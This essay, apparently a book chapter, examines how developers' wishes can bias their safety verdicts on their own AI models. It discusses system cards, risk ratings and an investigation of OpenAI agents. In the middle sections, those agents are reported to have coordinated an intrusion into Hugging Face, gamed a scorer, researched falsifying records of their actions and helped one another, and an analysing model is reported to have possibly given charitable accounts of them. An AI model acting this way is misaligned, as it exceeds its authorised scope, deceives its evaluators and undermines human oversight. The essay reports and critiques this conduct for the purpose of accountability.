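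The pessimists' defenders point out that many pessimists could earn more elsewhere and were worried before anyone paid them to be. That is a good answer to the charge of greed, but people also care what their colleagues think of them, and being able to earn more elsewhere doesn't remove that pressure. Engineers at AI companies could offer the same defence, and the same objection would apply.

The experiments described earlier can't settle these accusations, because nobody can randomly assign researchers to careers. A motive also wouldn't make a claim false. As Sperber argues, people can assess an argument from someone they distrust, so a shareholder's motive matters mainly when people have to take her word for something.

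Suppose a reader thinks a new model is 80% likely to be safe. The developer, who wants to release it, would call 99% of safe models safe, but also 60% of unsafe ones. An outside reviewer would call 95% of safe models safe, and 10% of unsafe ones. The reader's confidence after hearing each verdict should be:

| Verdict | From the developer | From the outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 87% sure it is safe | 97% sure it is safe |
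| "Unsafe" | 91% sure it is unsafe | 82% sure it is unsafe |

When a developer wants to find that its AI system has good intentions, a favorable finding is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, and an unfavorable one is stronger. A reader who suspects the developer wanted a favorable finding has reason to ask for independent evidence before accepting it, even without proof that this desire affected the result.

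### Developers' verdicts on their own models

AI companies publish system cards that describe how they tested a model and what they found. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 noted that the company had assessed an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. By September, Anthropic had raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", a change that its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes to recent incidents that had increased the company's uncertainty. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 repeated the "low" rating.

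By the reasoning above, the change deserves more trust than the rating, because a company that only wanted good news would have had no reason to make it. But the change required little sacrifice from Anthropic, which released the models anyway.

The rating refers to the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, so it reflects more than a judgement of what the model intends. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which sets out the case for the rating, also claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. Both claims could be true even if Anthropic were wrong about a model's aims.

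The claim about hidden aims is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general, but unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this claim, based on experience with earlier models, training processes that researchers had designed adversarially, the training these models received, and the results of alignment tests. Two conclude only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", and the other two that it is "unlikely". It is reasonable to combine them into a stronger conclusion if they are fairly independent of each other.

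Biases could also multiply when an assessor combines several arguments against hidden misalignment. Suppose the odds of hidden misalignment start at 1 to 1 and she thinks each argument divides them by three. Four arguments bring the probability down to about 1.2%. If she slightly overrated each argument and it should only have halved the odds, the probability is 5.9%, nearly five times as high. If the arguments all assume that models behave the same way in tests as elsewhere, they also provide less evidence than four independent arguments would.

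Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its assessment, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In the Risk Report, Claude, the family of models being assessed, also reviews the assessment. Claude may well catch mistakes, and its criticisms would be more useful than its approval, which is weak evidence because a misaligned model could have its own reasons to approve.

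Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best scores of any so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which runs models through thousands of simulated scenarios. These scores are compatible with a risk rating worse than July's, because a model can do better on the tests while its developer becomes less sure that the tests would reveal a problem.

OpenAI made a costlier judgment the same month. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. If developers judged models according to what they wished were true, we would expect OpenAI to have made excuses for the model, since a shelved release brings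 in no money.

However, OpenAI also had an interest in avoiding another incident. Its agents had broken into another company's systems two months earlier, and a second incident could have hurt OpenAI more than a delay. The decision shows that a company can put test results ahead of its wish to release a model when the failure is obvious. That wish can influence its judgment more when the results are ambiguous.

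### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident were after

OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, when they were supposed to be doing a set of hacking exercises in isolation. OpenAI invited in METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days at the company. About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

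Wijk and colleagues think that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to their exercises. The people who created the exercises estimated that 30% to 40% were impossible to complete in the intended way, and agents with impossible exercises were looking for some other way to pass. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed that the scorer would check how they had got them, a check OpenAI hadn't set up.

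The investigators drew much of this from the agents' written reasoning, which doesn't always reliably show what caused their behaviour. But the behaviour itself supports the same conclusion. When one approach failed, the agents tried others that would serve the same purpose, as we would expect of a system with an aim. They also researched ways to falsify the record of their actions, and discussed the deception openly in their reasoning. They seemed not to expect the scorer to look at that reasoning, so they had little motive to disguise it. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents said the falsification was meant to fool the scorer, never people.

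The agents' reasons for helping each other are less clear. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but would give the others useful information. Wijk and colleagues describe a general inclination to help "peers", which sounds like loyalty. But other agents had recruited some of these volunteers because the volunteers had little budget left, and had pointed out to at least one that it had no score to lose. One researcher also noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have been following a habit or treating messages as instructions.

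Planned Obsolescence, a blog, published one investigator's personal view that the incident was a major warning and might be the last. A reader suggested a simpler explanation of the agents' motives: perhaps the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so.

None of these explanations requires hostility to people, but they aren't reassuring. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part. At least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious.

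How a developer explains misbehaviour affects how it tries to fix it. OpenAI asked the investigators to consider whether the exercises had contributed to the misbehaviour. It had an interest in the answer, because if they had, some of the blame would fall on the exercises. The evidence supports the view that they contributed, since the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. But a developer that fixed only the exercises might leave its agents ready to break rules whenever a task seems to require it.

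### An investigation with its own pressures

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a Hugging Face code repository under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second analysis, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents had approved the change.

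A tendency to accept whatever account it reads could explain the model's charitable summaries, even if it had no wish to protect its fellow AI systems. Either way, the investigators warn that their description of the agents' reasoning may be too charitable, and they can't rule out that the model misled them.

The investigators also disclose pressures on themselves. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and the investigators used about $400,000 worth. They knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they say this affected some decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. These disclosures are a reason to trust the report more than one by investigators who had the same pressures and didn't mention them, but readers can't tell from them how much the pressures softened the report.

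OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance on which questions to cover. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR thinks a full investigation should also examine whether the agents would have done something worse, whether particular training had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. This investigation did not cover those questions, so the investigators could describe the agents' apparent goals that week but not explain how those goals had become so strong.

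### Making wishful verdicts harder to reach

A developer can decide what would count as a failure before running a test, and research on how people judge studies suggests why this helps. Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto (2024) found that people rated a study's methods much lower when they knew its results went against their politics than when they didn't know the results. Someone who has to approve the method before seeing the results can't mark it down because of them.

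Fixed criteria stop working when a test becomes too easy. The outside review *Claude Opus 4.6* criticises Anthropic for releasing that model after its usual tests could no longer rule out a higher level of risk in autonomous AI research. The company relied on a survey of its employees instead. The employees probably knew better than anyone what the model could do in their own work, but they also stood to gain from the release. The reviewer objected to how Anthropic reached its decision, but agreed with the decision itself and considered other companies' procedures worse.

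Companies may also have good reasons to revise their criteria, such as finding that an old threshold measured the wrong thing. Anthropic's Risk Report lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. To judge a revision, though, an outsider needs to know whether the company made it before or after seeing how its new model performed.

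Whether failures are found also depends on who looks for them. In an experiment by Erica Dawson and her colleagues (2002), people had to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. About 15% normally chose the cards that could disprove it, compared with about 50% of those told that the rule implied they might die early. People can therefore test a reassuring conclusion better when they want it to be false. A company could reward some of its reviewers for finding problems, although reviewers whose income depends on finding them have a reason to exaggerate.

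Agreement between reviewers is better evidence if they write down their verdicts before they talk, just as a mechanic's agreement with a buyer is better evidence if he hasn't heard her opinion first.

Outsiders also need to hear about disagreements. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 rated the risk "very low but not negligible". An internal team that challenges such assessments could read the unredacted text, and the company planned to show it to some external reviewers. This gives reviewers a chance to object, but readers can't consider their objections if they are kept private.

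The agreement for the Hugging Face investigation let OpenAI remove any non-public information. As a partial safeguard, the investigators could state whether the removals had hidden anything important to their conclusions. They said that none had, except where the report noted it. Some critics still want investigators to have full access and control over what they publish, as in air accident inquiries, and think the law may have to require companies to let them in.

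### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026) reported that he proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI, promised that his company would do the same.

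An evaluator who works inside a company could see results before anyone has chosen which ones to publish, and could ask for tests that the company hadn't thought of or wanted to run. But after months of working alongside developers, she may come to share their hopes. Her independence would depend on who pays her, who can dismiss her and whether she can publish without the company's approval.

The clearest public result so far came ten days after the essay, when Anthropic described Claude Opus 5.5 as its first release since the call to pace the frontier. It named METR and an organisation called Frontier Design among the external evaluators that had tested the model before release. Anthropic had also broadened its own alignment tests to include impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, the conditions under which OpenAI's agents had gone wrong.

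Testing a model before its release is a more limited role than working inside the company during training. The summary of the Opus 5.5 system card cites external testing to support Anthropic's finding that the model remains far from replacing its research staff. The summary refers readers to Anthropic's own August Risk Report for the conclusion that the risk from misalignment is low.
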